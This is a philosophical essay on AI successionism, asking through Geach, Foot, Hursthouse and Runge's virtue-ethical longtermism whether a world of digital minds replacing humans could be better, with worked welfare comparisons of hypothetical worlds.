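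Pigden's paper also bears on Geach's view that an obligation always belongs to somebody. Pigden thinks that famine ought to be abolished, though he may have no idea who ought to do what about it, and it sounds natural to say so. A successionist can therefore say that a world of artificial successors ought to exist, but it would not follow that anyone has a duty to build it.

### "An intrinsically good state of mind"

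In *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001), Michael Zimmerman argues that a sentence calling something good easily passes the splitting test once it says in what way the thing is good. "This is an apple that is good to eat" splits into "this is an apple" and "this is good to eat", and he treats a painting that is good to look at the same way. He then asks whether "this is an intrinsically good state of mind" also splits, into "this is a state of mind" and "this is intrinsically good". If it does, "intrinsically good" works like "red", and defenders of the view that some worlds are better than others have an adjective they can use to compare them.

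In *On Geach on Good* (2007), Sven Danielsson replies that the apple sentence is not a fair example because it already contains two statements joined by "that", and Geach never denied that joined statements can be separated. A fair test must put the adjective in front of the noun, as in "this is a good apple to eat", which does not seem to split into "this is good" and "this is an apple to eat". Zimmerman's last example can be split only if we first rewrite it as "a state of mind that is intrinsically good", which is a different sentence. Danielsson seems to be right.

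Danielsson does not conclude that talk of intrinsic value is nonsense. He notes that its defenders use nouns when they explain it, as in "a good ultimate end" and "a good thing to promote". He then proposes a more careful version of Geach's thesis, in which every meaningful use of "good" or "better" comes with a set of things that the speaker is comparing. Size works differently, since fleas, elephants and planets all have a place in one ordering of physical objects by size, and "a big flea" picks out a part of it. Danielsson denies that there is one ordering of everything by goodness, from which "a better life" and "a better world" each pick out a part.

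Danielsson's defence of Geach denies that better worlds and better lives belong to one ordering, but it doesn't rule out ordering worlds among themselves. That may be all the successionist needs, if a world can be a good thing to promote. *Who needs 'just plain' goodness*, a reply to Almotahari and Hosein, proposes that moral philosophers give up plain goodness and study the property of being a good state of affairs. They would still have to say what makes one state of affairs better than another, since the noun "state of affairs" doesn't supply a standard.

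### Sentences that need no noun

Some judgements of good and bad don't seem to be about a thing of any kind. Analytic Scholastic's blog post *Geach on Good and Evil* (2016) gives the example that it is bad that animals suffer needlessly in factory farms. This can't be just a way of blaming the farmers, because it would still be bad if the animals suffered in a natural disaster. Geach would need a noun for "bad" to describe, but "a bad proposition" is silly, and it isn't clear what standard "a bad state of affairs" would set. The post also argues that "state of affairs" can't be a hidden noun in the judgement, because a philosopher who denies that states of affairs exist can still believe that it is bad that animals suffer, whereas nobody can consistently believe that a man is a good robber and that there are no robbers.

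Rach Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, gives similar examples, such as "it is good that the Nazis lost the war", which seems to mean something different from "the Nazis' defeat was good for a lot of people". Cosker-Rowland also points out that people argue about whether democracy, friendship and the punishment of wrongdoers have value beyond their benefits. If Geach were right, those people would not be disagreeing.

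Foot has a reply to most of these examples. "It is bad that animals suffer" may mean that a compassionate person would wish it otherwise, and she allows that use. The suffering is also bad for the animals, and the Nazis' defeat was good for many people, so neither case shows that anything can be good without being good for someone. Cosker-Rowland has an example to meet this point. In it, the only person who would benefit from saving a rainforest is an evil man whom we don't care about. We would still seem to have reason to hope that the forest survives, and the reason isn't that it would be good for him. This is a better example, though many readers will find it hard to ignore the forest's animals.

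### What everyone has reason to prefer

Cosker-Rowland explains what the different uses of "good" have in common in terms of reasons. If a knife is a good knife, anyone who wants a knife has reason to want it. If something is good for Ann, anyone who cares about Ann has reason to favour it. If something is plainly good, everyone has reason to respond positively to it, whatever they want and whomever they care about.

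The successionist can adopt this without keeping plain goodness as a separate property. On what we can call the preference view, World B is better than World A if an impartial agent has reason to prefer B. An impartial agent gives nothing extra weight just because it is hers. The view draws on an older idea, held in some form by Franz Brentano, C. D. Broad, W. D. Ross and A. C. Ewing, that for a thing to be good is for it to be fitting to favour it.

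This also gives Cosker-Rowland an answer to Kraut's complaint that being good, period, adds no reason to act. If a holiday would give someone pleasure, the pleasure is his reason to go. He doesn't have a second reason because the holiday would be good for him, or a third because it would be good, period. So Kraut is right that being good, period, adds nothing, but the same is true of being good *for* someone, which he wants to keep. If this is correct, the successionist's case depends on particular features of the successors' lives, such as their bliss, and on whether those features give everyone a reason.

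The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses objections to the preference view. Brand Blanshard thought the view gets things backwards, because it is fitting to value a thing only if the thing is already good. Ewing answered that some ordinary feature of the thing, such as being pleasant, makes it fitting to value. Others imagine a demon who threatens to torture people unless they value him for his own sake. The threat gives them a reason to value him, but he isn't good, so the view has to exclude such reasons, and philosophers disagree about how.

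The last objection bears most directly on extinction. Krister Bykvist imagines a situation in which there are happy egrets and nobody to welcome their happiness. If the happiness of egrets is good, this situation would seem good too, yet nobody can welcome it, because anyone who did would make it false that there was nobody to welcome the egrets' happiness. The example is a problem for attitudes like welcoming, which require their object to be real, or at least believed to be real. Preferring one possible world to another doesn't require this, so people alive today can prefer, or dread, a world with nobody like them in it, which is all the preference view needs.

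### How everyone fares, added up

The other way to compare worlds without plain goodness is to start from how well things go for each individual, a notion Kraut accepts and Geach has no reason to deny. A rule then combines these individual levels of welfare into a ranking of worlds, and "better" means only "higher in that ranking". On the total view, the better world is the one with the larger sum of welfare. Other rules use the average, or give extra weight to the worst off.

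This makes the word clear but, like the bare demand for as much pleasure as possible, it gives nobody a reason to want a larger total. To give one, a defender of the rule has to return either to the preference view and claim that an impartial agent would prefer the larger total, or to Foot and claim that a benevolent person would prefer it.

### Two worlds

Suppose World A holds 10 billion humans, each at welfare 80, and World B holds 1 trillion digital minds, each at welfare 10. On the total view, A scores 800 billion and B scores 10 trillion, so B is 12.5 times as good. Getting from the description to this verdict takes four steps.

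| Step | Someone who adds up welfare | Someone who asks what to prefer | Geach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Say how well each inhabitant lives | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this means well for a creature of its kind |
| 2. Put humans and digital minds on one scale | Yes, an exact one | Yes, perhaps a rough one | Doubtful |
| 3. Add up the numbers | Yes | Perhaps | No objection to the arithmetic |
| 4. Call the world with the larger sum better | Yes, by definition | Only if every impartial agent has reason to prefer it | No |

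Geach can accept the numbers and agree that B contains more welfare, but he still stops at the last step and asks what anyone adds by calling B a better world. The total view and the preference view disagree at an earlier step, where welfare is added up. An impartial agent might well prefer A's ten billion very good lives to B's trillion rather poor ones, and the average rule also favours A, by 80 to 10. This disagreement doesn't depend on B's inhabitants being machines. If they were all human, the total view would still favour B by the same margin, and many people would still find that hard to accept. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to an extreme case of this result, in which the lives in the larger population are barely worth living.

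With digital minds, the verdict also depends on the second step, which assumes that one point of welfare is the same amount in a human being and in a digital mind, and that zero marks the same level in both. If a digital point were worth only 0.08 of a human point, the two worlds would be equal, and if it were worth less, A would be better. A would also be better if we had set the zero 9.5 points too low for the digital minds, because a life scored at 10 would really be worth half a point and B would total only 500 billion. That error is small on a scale where human lives score 80, and it is hard to see how anyone could rule it out.

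Shiller recommends a version of succession in which, he supposes, the artificial creatures could have better lives than ours. So let World C hold 10 billion digital minds at welfare 90. C has higher total and average welfare than A, and an impartial agent who accepts the figures would presumably prefer it. The case for C depends entirely on the assumption that 90 in a digital mind is more than 80 in a human being.

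Whether a digital mind with a welfare score of 90 has more welfare than a human with a score of 80 depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, and pleasure is the same sort of thing in both, there is a fact about which life has more of it, though measuring it might be extremely difficult. But if welfare is flourishing, as Foot and Lott think, the two scores measure different things. The human's score measures how close that life comes to living well as a human being, and the digital mind's score measures how close it comes to living well as whatever it is. A thriving owl and a struggling mole rat differ in how well they live as members of their kinds, but it doesn't follow that the owl has more of some quantity.

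### Whose reasons?

A Neo-Aristotelian can also question the preference view's appeal to an impartial agent. That view concerns what there is reason to prefer, and on Foot's account good human reasoning takes account of what human beings need. In *Natural Goodness* she argues that we judge how well a tiger hunts by how tigers live, not from the premise that its survival is a better state of affairs. If we judge preferences in the same way, what it is fitting to prefer may depend on the life form of the one who prefers. Indifference between A and C might be a defect in a human being, while a preference for C might be no defect in a digital mind. We could not then infer from these attitudes which world is better, because on the preference view "better" means what any impartial agent has reason to prefer.

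One objection is that this reply abandons impartiality. An agent who prefers a world because it contains her own kind gives extra weight to what is hers, which is what Page meant by speciesism. The reply may also excuse too much. If the life form of some intelligent predators made it fitting for them to prefer a world without us, we could say that their victory would be bad for us, but not that they preferred the wrong world.

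The Neo-Aristotelian can keep some impartiality. A fair judge treats the parties before her alike, guided by a human sense of what fairness requires. Similarly, a human being could hold that a digital mind's pain matters no less for being digital, without being neutral about whether human beings should exist. Many people want to treat foreigners justly and also want their own country to survive. But this is impartiality about how we treat those who exist, whereas the preference view requires impartiality about who should exist.

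Cosker-Rowland distinguishes what makes something good from why those features count as good-making, which might seem to reconcile the two sides. Pleasure might count as good only because clear-thinking human beings would judge it so, yet still be good, period, and not merely good for human beings. A Neo-Aristotelian could then say that human nature explains why A is better, and that A really is better. This works well as long as there is only one group of judges, but the succession claim adds another. If clear-thinking digital minds judged that C was better, someone would have to say whose judgement determines which world is better.

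Two things would settle whether A and C can be compared. One is a theory of welfare that measures humans and digital minds in the same unit and from the same zero. A theory of pleasure might do this, but a theory of flourishing probably can't. The other is an argument that some reasons for preferring one world to another hold for any rational being, whatever its life form. If there are such reasons, the successionist can ask us to weigh C against A without favouring our own kind. If there are none, humans can still ask which world they have reason to want, but a digital mind may have good reason to answer differently.

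## Continuance of the species as an end in Hursthouse's ethics

Part III of Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) offers a test of whether a character trait is a virtue, and one of the ends it considers is the continuance of the species. Although being happy to see humanity replaced seems to be a trait that fails this test, a verdict against successionists is harder to reach, partly because Hursthouse meant the test for traits, not for acts or policies, and partly because philosophers disagree about what her list of ends is for.

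### From plants to wolves

Hursthouse starts with how botanists and students of animal behaviour judge living things. A botanist judges a tomato plant by whether its parts, such as its roots, and its operations, such as taking up water and setting fruit, help it to survive and its species to continue. Animals also act, and many have emotions and desires, which can be defective too, as in a fox with no fear of dogs. Such animals can also enjoy themselves and suffer, so a fox whose teeth hurt all its life does badly even if it lives long and breeds. For animals that live in groups, such as wolves, the judgement also depends on whether a member helps the group to work well.

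| Living thing | What Hursthouse assesses | The ends it should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts and operations | Individual survival; continuance of the species |
| Solitary animals | Parts, operations, actions, and emotions and desires | The same, and characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain |
| Social animals | The same four aspects | The same, and the good functioning of the group |
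| Human beings | Emotions and desires, actions from inclination, and actions from reason, but not bodily health | The same four ends, in ways that people can rightly see as good |

Settegast explains in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* that, on this account, a group functions well when life in it helps its members towards the other three ends. Settegast adds that nobody should judge an animal by a single end, because the ends limit one another and a good specimen serves them all together. An animal that gives an alarm call puts itself at risk, which might look like a fault if only its own survival counted. Copp and Sobel imagine in *Morality and Virtue* a vet who cares for each animal as a doctor cares for a patient, and who disapproves of alarm calls for this reason. Hursthouse would presumably approve of them, because they help the group.

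Copp and Sobel use the vet to argue that there are several reasonable ways to judge animals and that Hursthouse hasn't shown why hers has special authority. This seems right, since her list of ends may look natural only because it already resembles what people care about in one another. If so, wolves can illustrate human goodness without proving anything about it, and they give a successionist who rejects the list for human beings no reason to accept it.

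### The human case and the criterion

Because human beings act for reasons, Hursthouse adds actions from reason to what she assesses. She leaves out bodily health, since a bad liver doesn't make anyone a bad human being in the ethical sense. She keeps the same four ends. Others have proposed a fifth, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife, but she thinks reason changes how people pursue the four ends and doesn't supply another.

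Lionesses raise their cubs in much the same way everywhere, but people raise children in small families and large ones, with grandparents and in boarding schools, and anyone can ask whether their own people's way is a good one. So how people usually raise children doesn't show how they ought to. Hursthouse says the characteristic human way of living is a rational way, which is "any way that we can rightly see as good". People can be wrong about which ways are good, and she accepts that very few of them may live in the characteristic human way. Copp and Sobel find this account close to empty, because it tells people to do what they have reason to do but not what that is.

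Hursthouse answers that the four ends still restrict what can count as a virtue. In *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism* (2002), she says that a virtuous character trait must tend to promote the four ends, or at least not work against them. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a fondness for crosswords meets it without being a virtue. The survival and enjoyment in question are those of the person who has the trait, while the other two ends concern the species and the group. She admits that she relied on context and examples to convey this for almost fifty pages of her book before making it explicit.

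The criterion applies to character traits. In *Environmental Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse explains that a trait involves more than behavior. An honest person tells the truth for certain reasons, is distressed by dishonesty, is quick to notice when people are about to go along with a lie without meaning to, and has the practical wisdom to work out what to do. Honesty fairly clearly promotes the four ends, since without it people could hardly cooperate or pass on what they know. Hursthouse also suggests that a disposition to feel wonder at the right things, such as nature, may be a virtue. It probably does less for anyone's survival, but it could meet the criterion because it doesn't work against the ends.

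Hursthouse's example of a trait that may fail the criterion is the benevolence that Peter Singer recommends, which ignores species boundaries. She hesitantly doubts that it is a virtue, because it seems unlikely to serve the continuance of the species and the good functioning of the group as well as people's present, more partial benevolence. But the criterion doesn't require a trait to serve these ends as well as its rivals do. If a trait only has to avoid harming the ends, Singer's benevolence has a fair chance of qualifying, since someone can care about animals everywhere and still raise a family. Shiller's argument for succession relies on a similar impartiality between humans and artificial creatures, so whether that impartiality can count as a virtue also depends largely on how strictly one applies the criterion.

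### Hooker's objection

Brad Hooker thinks Hursthouse's theory is the most interesting version of virtue ethics, but that its faults should push it towards a kind of rule-consequentialism, on which the right rules or dispositions are roughly those that would have the best consequences if people in general adopted them. One of his objections, in *The Collapse of Virtue Ethics* (2002), is that homosexuality would be a vice by Hursthouse's criterion. If everyone desired only people of their own sex, there would be far fewer children, so the orientation can seem a threat to the continuance of the species. Anyone who is sure that homosexuality is not a vice would have reason to reject the criterion if Hooker is right.

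Hursthouse replied in the same volume of the journal *Utilitas* that homosexuality is not a character trait, so the criterion doesn't apply to it. A gay man may be kind or cruel, brave or cowardly, like anybody else, and those are the traits to assess. This is a good answer to Hooker, but it doesn't tell us what to say about a real character trait that had the same effect on the number of births.

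She says the same about vegetarianism, which is a practice and not a trait, though compassion may well require it. Hooker had objected that the moral reason not to eat meat mainly concerns the animals, whatever the benefits to us, and he couldn't see how Hursthouse's theory could account for this. Her view seems to have room for it, because the ends matter only in judging whether compassion is a virtue, and a compassionate person who gives up meat is thinking about the animals.

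Hursthouse even allows that courage may require someone to sacrifice their life for an animal or an alien, which is surprising in an ethics that has the continuance of the human species among its ends. This also partly answers an objection from Copp and Sobel. They argue that if a nonhuman creature were as rational and nice as we are, Hursthouse would have to call it a moral defect not to exploit the creature if doing so made human life go better. But a just and compassionate person wouldn't exploit it, even to benefit her own people. Copp and Sobel could still ask why compassion for aliens passes the test when Singer's benevolence may not, and I doubt Hursthouse has a clear answer.

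### Choosing to have no children

In *On Virtue Ethics* Hursthouse asks whether monks and nuns fall short as human beings because they don't reproduce. She answers that celibacy is a practice, which is good or bad depending on whether it is compatible with the virtues. It may be selfish or foolish for one person and part of a good life for another.

Foot's view that choosing to have no children need not be a defect rests on her claim in *Natural Goodness* that having and raising children is not an ultimate good for human beings. She reasons that other goods, such as work that needs doing, can give a man or a woman reason to renounce family life. She doesn't play down the good of having children, but she locates it in things like parents' love and ambition for their children and the special role of grandparents, which have no place in the lives of animals.

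A duty to reproduce is therefore difficult to derive from the biological importance of reproduction. Hursthouse notes in her reply that she and Hooker agree there could be such a duty in certain circumstances. The obvious case would be a population so small that it was about to die out.

Foot had no need to mention that the people in her examples live among others who are raising children. A nun who gives up family life may well spend her days teaching those children. It isn't clear that the nun's reasons would be as good if everyone else gave up family life too.

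### What the four ends are for

How much the criterion counts against a successionist also depends on why the four ends should matter to a being that can choose how to live. On one reading, nature supplies the ends and the virtues are founded on them, so honesty is a virtue because it serves the ends. Copp and Sobel use Singer's benevolence to pose a dilemma for this reading. Suppose that his benevolence doesn't serve the ends. If it follows that nobody has a good moral reason to adopt it, then nature determines how human beings should be, which Hursthouse expressly denies. If it doesn't follow, then the ends have no authority over us, and little of her naturalism remains.

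Settegast replies that Hursthouse never offered the four ends as a foundation. Hursthouse agrees with the philosopher John McDowell that people can examine their ethical beliefs only from within the outlook they grew up with, and she borrows Otto Neurath's picture of a ship whose planks must be replaced gradually at sea. People treat considerations such as "I promised her" or "You need this more than I do" as good reasons, and they are more certain of them than of any philosophical proof. On Settegast's reading, the ends help to explain why these are good reasons. The continuance of the species is one result of acting well, though honest people don't tell the truth for that purpose. Settegast therefore thinks that Christopher Gowans is mistaken to treat the ends as a test that should yield a universal morality by itself.

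Hursthouse's reply to Hooker supports Settegast here. Hursthouse says that the clause about the continuance of the species doesn't specify a foundational value, and that she follows McDowell in rejecting foundationalism.

Settegast also makes the stronger claim that the ends are what Wittgenstein called hinge propositions, which must stay in place for argument to be possible. Anyone who reasons about what to do would then already be taking the ends for granted. This is plausible for one of Hursthouse's beliefs, that the ends can be harmonised so that people can live well, since deliberating would have little point if no way of life could be satisfactory. It is less plausible for the continuance of the species. Two people who knew they were the last human beings could still argue about how to share their food fairly, and we would understand them.

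If Settegast is right only about the weaker claim, then a successionist is not simply failing to reason. But a lack of concern for future human beings might still fit badly with the other things we count as good reasons.

### Indifference to whether there are humans after us

Suppose that Ines, an engineer, keeps her promises, is kind to her colleagues and doesn't want anyone to die early, but doesn't care whether any human beings live after the present generation.

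The criterion applies only if this indifference is a character trait and not just an opinion. Hursthouse makes a related point about the philosopher Paul Taylor, who wrote as if people could simply adopt an attitude of respect for nature. She objects that this would take a transformation of character, which nobody achieves by reading a book and making a decision. Likewise, a student who finds Shiller's argument convincing but still worries about what the world will be like for his grandchildren isn't really indifferent. Ines is indifferent if it shows in what she notices and feels. A danger two hundred years away doesn't strike her as a reason to act, and she sees no point in planting a forest that will take that long to grow.

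Ines's trait doesn't promote the continuance of the species, so the question is whether the trait harms that continuance. It makes more sense to judge this by what would happen if people in general had the trait than by its effect in Ines alone, which is almost nothing. One person's dishonesty also makes almost no difference, but it would be odd to excuse a liar because most other people tell the truth.

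For most of history, hardly anyone can have had children for the sake of the species. People had them out of love or desire, because they needed help on the farm, or by accident, and a society of people like Ines could go on doing so indefinitely. As long as the species continues without anyone's trying, indifference to its continuance may be harmless, and would then pass the lenient wording of the test.

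This trait stops being harmless once the species needs people to look after its future. If people could end humanity, by war or by building something that replaces it, then somebody has to care enough to avoid doing so, and a society of people like Ines might not. On this view, the same trait could be harmless in the Middle Ages and a vice now. Hursthouse could probably accept this, since she says that virtuous character traits have to be historically situated because human beings are, and that a modern city-dweller could hardly show a right orientation to nature in just the ways that hunter-gatherers may have.

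Hursthouse's test also doesn't specify how long the species must continue, so Ines might say that a few more centuries would be enough. Runge extends the requirement to the far future, which would make that reply harder to defend.

On Settegast's reading, we would look instead at Ines's other reasons. Hursthouse says our present task is to develop the virtues in ourselves and our children, in the hope of leaving them a world that we haven't ruined. Ines can share this hope for the children already alive, but she has to stop there, and it is hard to say why. A good life for a child usually includes the chance to have children of her own and to want good lives for them. Someone who loves the child but doesn't care about this isn't contradicting herself, though her love seems oddly short-sighted.

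Ines might say that she is only being humble. Hursthouse counts proper humility as a virtue, opposed to arrogance, and denies that Darwin gives us any reason to think of ourselves as the top species. But the humility she has in mind is about not treating other living things as ours to dispose of, and people can do this and still care about their own kind.

### Whether the other ends could outweigh it

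If indifference is inimical to the continuance of the species, Ines could still argue that it serves the other ends. People like her might be happier because they would worry less about the distant future. Hursthouse does not say how to weigh one end against another. On a strict reading of the criterion, no weighing is needed, since a trait that is inimical to any of the ends fails. But this reading seems too strict, because people sometimes die as a result of their courage, and she clearly counts courage as a virtue. She can say that courage still serves survival for the most part, when people need to defend themselves and their children. It would be harder to say that indifference serves the continuance of the species for the most part, unless anxious people have fewer children, which is unlikely.

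The good functioning of the group can't outweigh the continuance of the species either, at least if Settegast has defined it correctly. A group functions well when life in it helps its members towards the other three ends, and one of those is the continuance of the species. So a peaceful and friendly society that was dying out would not be functioning well in Hursthouse's sense. A successionist may reasonably object that this definition assumes what is in dispute.

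In Hursthouse's ethics, other considerations can come before the continuance of the species in particular decisions. She says that if anything is the "top value" in virtue ethics, it is acting virtuously, and she agrees with Aristotle that there are some things one must die rather than do. She also thinks it possible that we have damaged the natural world so badly that nobody will be able to live well for many generations, if ever. If the only way to keep humanity going were to enslave part of it, just people would refuse. Unlike Ines, someone who refuses for this reason may see the end of humanity as a terrible loss.

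### One builder and a whole society

Suppose Ines starts to build artificial successors. Since the criterion doesn't test acts, it applies to her work only through the traits the work expresses. She may be curious and generous, and expect the successors to live alongside people, in which case it is hard to find any trait harmful to the species. Or she may be vain, or not care what happens to everyone else. Most people would recognise these as faults without a list of ends.

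Like Ines, Foot's celibate does nothing herself to continue the species, but she gives up something in her own life and leaves other people free to raise families. If Ines's successors will replace everyone, she is deciding for people who never agreed to it. The complaint against her is then mainly one of justice, and it would hold even if the continuance of the species were not among the ends.

A whole society that builds its successors and has no more children is a different case, because here the trait is general and we don't have to imagine its effects. If people stop having children because they don't care whether anyone comes after them, this indifference plainly works against the continuance of the species and so cannot be a virtue. They would also have trouble passing it on. Hursthouse thinks adults should be able to teach children a preliminary version of a virtue that builds on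 some of the children's natural inclinations. These parents would have to teach their children, whom they presumably love, that it doesn't matter whether there are any children after them.

A society that built AI successors couldn't satisfy Hursthouse's end by calling them its descendants, as Hanson does, because that end is the continuance of the human species. She says that we evaluate ourselves as a species within the natural biological order, not as persons or rational agents. Copp and Sobel ask why being human should have priority over being rational. If Hursthouse can't answer them, the society could claim to be continuing the kind that matters, namely rational beings.

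The hardest case for Hursthouse is a society with no such indifference. Everyone in it has a good reason, of the sort Foot describes, for not having children. One is a nurse, another is caring for her parents, and many are working on the successors in the sincere belief that this will help people. Each might be a good human being, yet together they would end the species. Nothing here fails a test of character traits. Hursthouse can say at most that people with practical wisdom would notice the empty schools, and that this might be one of the circumstances in which someone has a duty to procreate. But she leaves open who would have the duty, and how much else in their lives they would have to give up for it.

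## The argument that a life form must be able to last

Richard Friedrich Runge (2024), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, argues against Ines's few more centuries without relying on a list of ends. He thinks concern for the far future follows from what it is to describe a life form at all. If he is right, anyone who judges human beings by the standard of their kind, as Foot does, is already committed to that concern.

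Longtermism is the view that, in William MacAskill's words, "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". Many longtermists are consequentialists, and the view seems hard to reconcile with virtue ethics. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or two strangers, and said that if he stops to ask whether he may prefer his wife, he has "one thought too many". Michael Slote argues that an empathetic person cares more about miners trapped today than about people in the far future, even if preventing future accidents would save more lives. Some philosophers respond by proposing new virtues, such as foresight, or by extending benevolence to later generations. Runge considers new virtues ad hoc, and he thinks that reshaping the old ones would undermine what distinguishes virtue ethics from consequentialism. So he starts instead from Thompson's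 natural histories.

### Swans and frogs

A natural history describes a species' complete life cycle, including reproduction. Suppose a naturalist wrote, "Mute swans pair for life and raise a single chick." If swans lived this way, 1,024 birds would have 512 offspring, those would have 256, and after ten generations one swan would be left without a mate. Runge concludes that the sentence can't be part of a valid description of swans. Under what he calls the sustainability requirement, the statements that describe how a species normally survives and reproduces must not together imply that it dies out.

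Whether a life form meets the requirement also depends on how dangerous its environment is. For a population to hold steady, each pair must leave on average two offspring that live to breed. If a pair lays *e* eggs and each has a chance *s* of surviving to breed, *e* × *s* must be at least 2. The imaginary swans fail even if every chick survives, because they lay only one egg per pair. Runge also imagines frogs that lay two eggs in a lifetime, in ponds where one egg in a thousand survives. For these frogs *e* × *s* is 0.002, and they would need to lay about 2,000 eggs to reach 2. A description of frogs therefore has to include the predators in the pond as well as the number of eggs.

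A species with a valid description may still die out. The requirement concerns only what would happen if its members lived as described under normal conditions, and conditions are not always normal.

### The trap, the cat and the asteroid

In Foot's example, a deer that outruns its herd and so falls into a trap is unlucky, but its speed is still a good quality. Runge would also call it bad luck if small meteorites fell on the forest every year and occasionally killed a deer. Deer don't need a defence against meteorites to live and breed reliably, so the strikes would be accidents even though they happened regularly. What counts as an accident also depends on the species. A slow deer caught by a wolf is defective as a deer, but an earthworm that the wolf steps on is only unlucky.

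Runge's main example is the Stephens Island wren, a small flightless bird whose last refuge, in the nineteenth century, was an island of less than one square mile. If a single infertile cat had arrived and eaten every wren, this would have been an accident. If cats settled and bred, a wren would avoid them only by a lucky accident, and Runge says that the description of the wren's habitat would then have to include cats. But a bird that escapes its enemies by running in the dark can't last among enemies that run faster and see well in the dark, so the old description of the wren fails the sustainability requirement, and a good runner is no longer a good wren. If a few wrens could still develop flight, naturalists would have to ask whether flying was now the standard for the species, although it had been a waste of energy before the cats came.

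Runge then supposes that a giant asteroid kills every human being. A thousand years ago, or even a century ago, this would have been an accident like the lone cat, but he thinks it would not be one if it happened next year. People now know that asteroids strike the Earth at long intervals and have caused mass extinctions, and in principle they could build something to deflect one. A deer has keen senses and quick legs to deal with wolves. Human beings have no particular habitat and few instinctive responses, but they have reason, and virtues such as courage, that let them deal with dangers of almost any kind. Runge argues that the asteroid is therefore now more like the wolf than the trap for human beings.

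The comparison works only up to a point, because deer that couldn't escape wolves would soon die out, whereas people have survived throughout their history without deflecting an asteroid. People know more and can build more than they could a century ago, so Runge has to hold that knowledge and ability alone can make a danger normal. This is plausible for a village that knows its river floods every fifty years and could build a bank, but less obvious for a danger that no human has ever faced. He also seems to go too far in denying that extinction next year would be an accident, since a society could watch the sky carefully and still have too little time to act. These doubts matter less for artificial successors, because people would be building their replacements themselves.

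### Martian grandparents

So far the argument requires only that each generation deal with the dangers it faces. Most animals affect their own young and nothing later. Runge imagines an eighteenth-century observer who plans for one of his descendants to bring cats to Stephens Island in the nineteenth century. The species may already be doomed, but the wrens he sees are still good wrens, because their way of life works in the conditions of their own time.

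Runge thinks human beings are different because they know that their species has a future and that they can affect it. He infers that the fate of later generations belongs in the description of the present one. He mentions that the Sun will eventually swell into a red giant and destroy the Earth. People now alive can't do much about that directly, but they can leave behind societies that are more or less likely to be able to move elsewhere.

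To support this step, Runge describes a species of rational Martians. When most of them become grandparents, a special sense alerts them, and they lose control of themselves and hunt down their grandchildren, usually killing them. Each generation in a way reproduces itself by having children, but a life form like this can't last. In a minority of Martians the sense doesn't work, and they turn murderous only if they find out some other way, such as being told. Runge argues that the minority set the standard, because only a description based on them can meet the requirement that a life form be able to last. He adds that dishonesty might be a virtue on Mars, since the Martians would need to keep the news from the grandparents.

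Runge says it would make no difference if the Martians killed through acquired habits rather than a genetic program, built robots to kill their descendants in the far future, or knowingly used up what a later generation would need to survive. A Spartan society that exposes its infants is no more able to last than one that kills them by hand.

The example shows that a life form that regularly destroys its own grandchildren is defective, which few people would deny. Extending this to the far future takes further argument. The Martian killers would end their species in a few generations, and any naturalist who watched them for a while would notice. A society that neglects a danger ten thousand years away might live well, and raise healthy children and grandchildren, for nearly all that time. Whether its way of life fails now or only later depends on whether what people know about the future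 is part of how they live now. Runge thinks it is, because human beings live by what they know. But his argument doesn't seem to rule out the view that distant dangers matter less than near ones.

### Why the end of the universe doesn't count

If the description of human life includes later generations, it seems that it should also include the end of the universe. In the distant future the universe will probably run down until no life is possible, and humans seem unable to prevent this. Every description of human life would then imply extinction, so none would be valid, and nobody could be a good or a bad human being.

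Runge replies that a description of a life form is meant to give its members a standard they can live up to. Once a species has used all its potential to survive, the final limit it meets is closer to an accident than to a part of its habitat. A future change counts as a normal danger for human beings only if the present generation can help later generations overcome it. The Sun's death may meet this condition, but the death of the universe apparently doesn't.

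This exemption is reasonable, but it would also cover the wrens if none of them could have developed flight, since they could not then have prevented their extinction. Runge says that revising the description of a habitat is useful only while the species may still adapt to the change. A wren whose species could not adapt would then keep its old standard and could still be a good wren. That seems right, as it does for a last generation of human beings, who could still be just or cruel to one another. But it means that a species can have a standard without having a future, so the link between the two is looser than the swan example suggests.

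Runge's exemption from fault for physical limits, such as the death of the universe, does not cover succession to AI, which would come about through what people choose to build. Sutton claims that succession is inevitable, and one engineer may be unable to stop it. But Runge asks what the present generation as a whole is able to do, and the whole generation could stop it.

### What would be wrong with dying out

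Runge calls his conclusion virtue-ethical longtermism and describes it as minimal and humanist. It is humanist because it gives priority to the survival of the descendants of the human species. It is minimal because it doesn't require them to be numerous or especially happy. Even a small group living under burdensome conditions might be enough, as long as it could last and its members could take responsibility and live virtuous lives. He places himself closer to Hans Jonas, the author of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, than to MacAskill.

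Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives the next century. A consequentialist longtermist can calculate that reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, and that few other uses of the same money would do as much good. Runge rejects the calculation because, like Geach and Foot, he thinks there is no species-independent good to add up. On this view, people could make the world redder by painting all the trees red, but they could not make it better by keeping lions in bliss with electrical brain stimulation. Neither the lions nor the people who did this to them would be good of their kind.

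On Runge's view, if humanity died out through the greed and gluttony of one generation, this would be bad because it showed that many people were vicious, or that even the virtuous among them lived in a dysfunctional society. The loss of future happiness would not be what made it bad. This view places the fault in the people who caused the extinction, and it seems to leave out most of what people fear about extinction.

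The view permits people to give money to a homeless person even when a charity that reduces the risk of extinction could make better use of it. Runge thinks that a person who only calculates may lose the capacity for compassion, and that societies of such people tend to become destructive. Empathy focused on the present, alongside the other virtues, may therefore be safer for the species in the long run. He supports this empirical claim mainly by referring to critics of modern society such as Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. A longtermist could reply that some people still need to do the calculations about risks such as asteroids.

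### From a rule for descriptions to a duty

The sustainability requirement applies to descriptions. If a naturalist writes that swans raise one chick, the naturalist has made a mistake, but no swan has done anything wrong. A real pair that raises a single chick may just have been unlucky. It isn't obvious how a requirement on descriptions could give anybody a duty.

Runge answers that the valid description sets the standard by which we judge individuals. If no valid description could include a trait, that trait can't be a virtue. Willingness to knowingly let the species die out for present pleasure is such a trait, so a person who has it is defective even if everyone else has it too. This part of the argument is sound if one accepts the requirement that a life form must be able to last.

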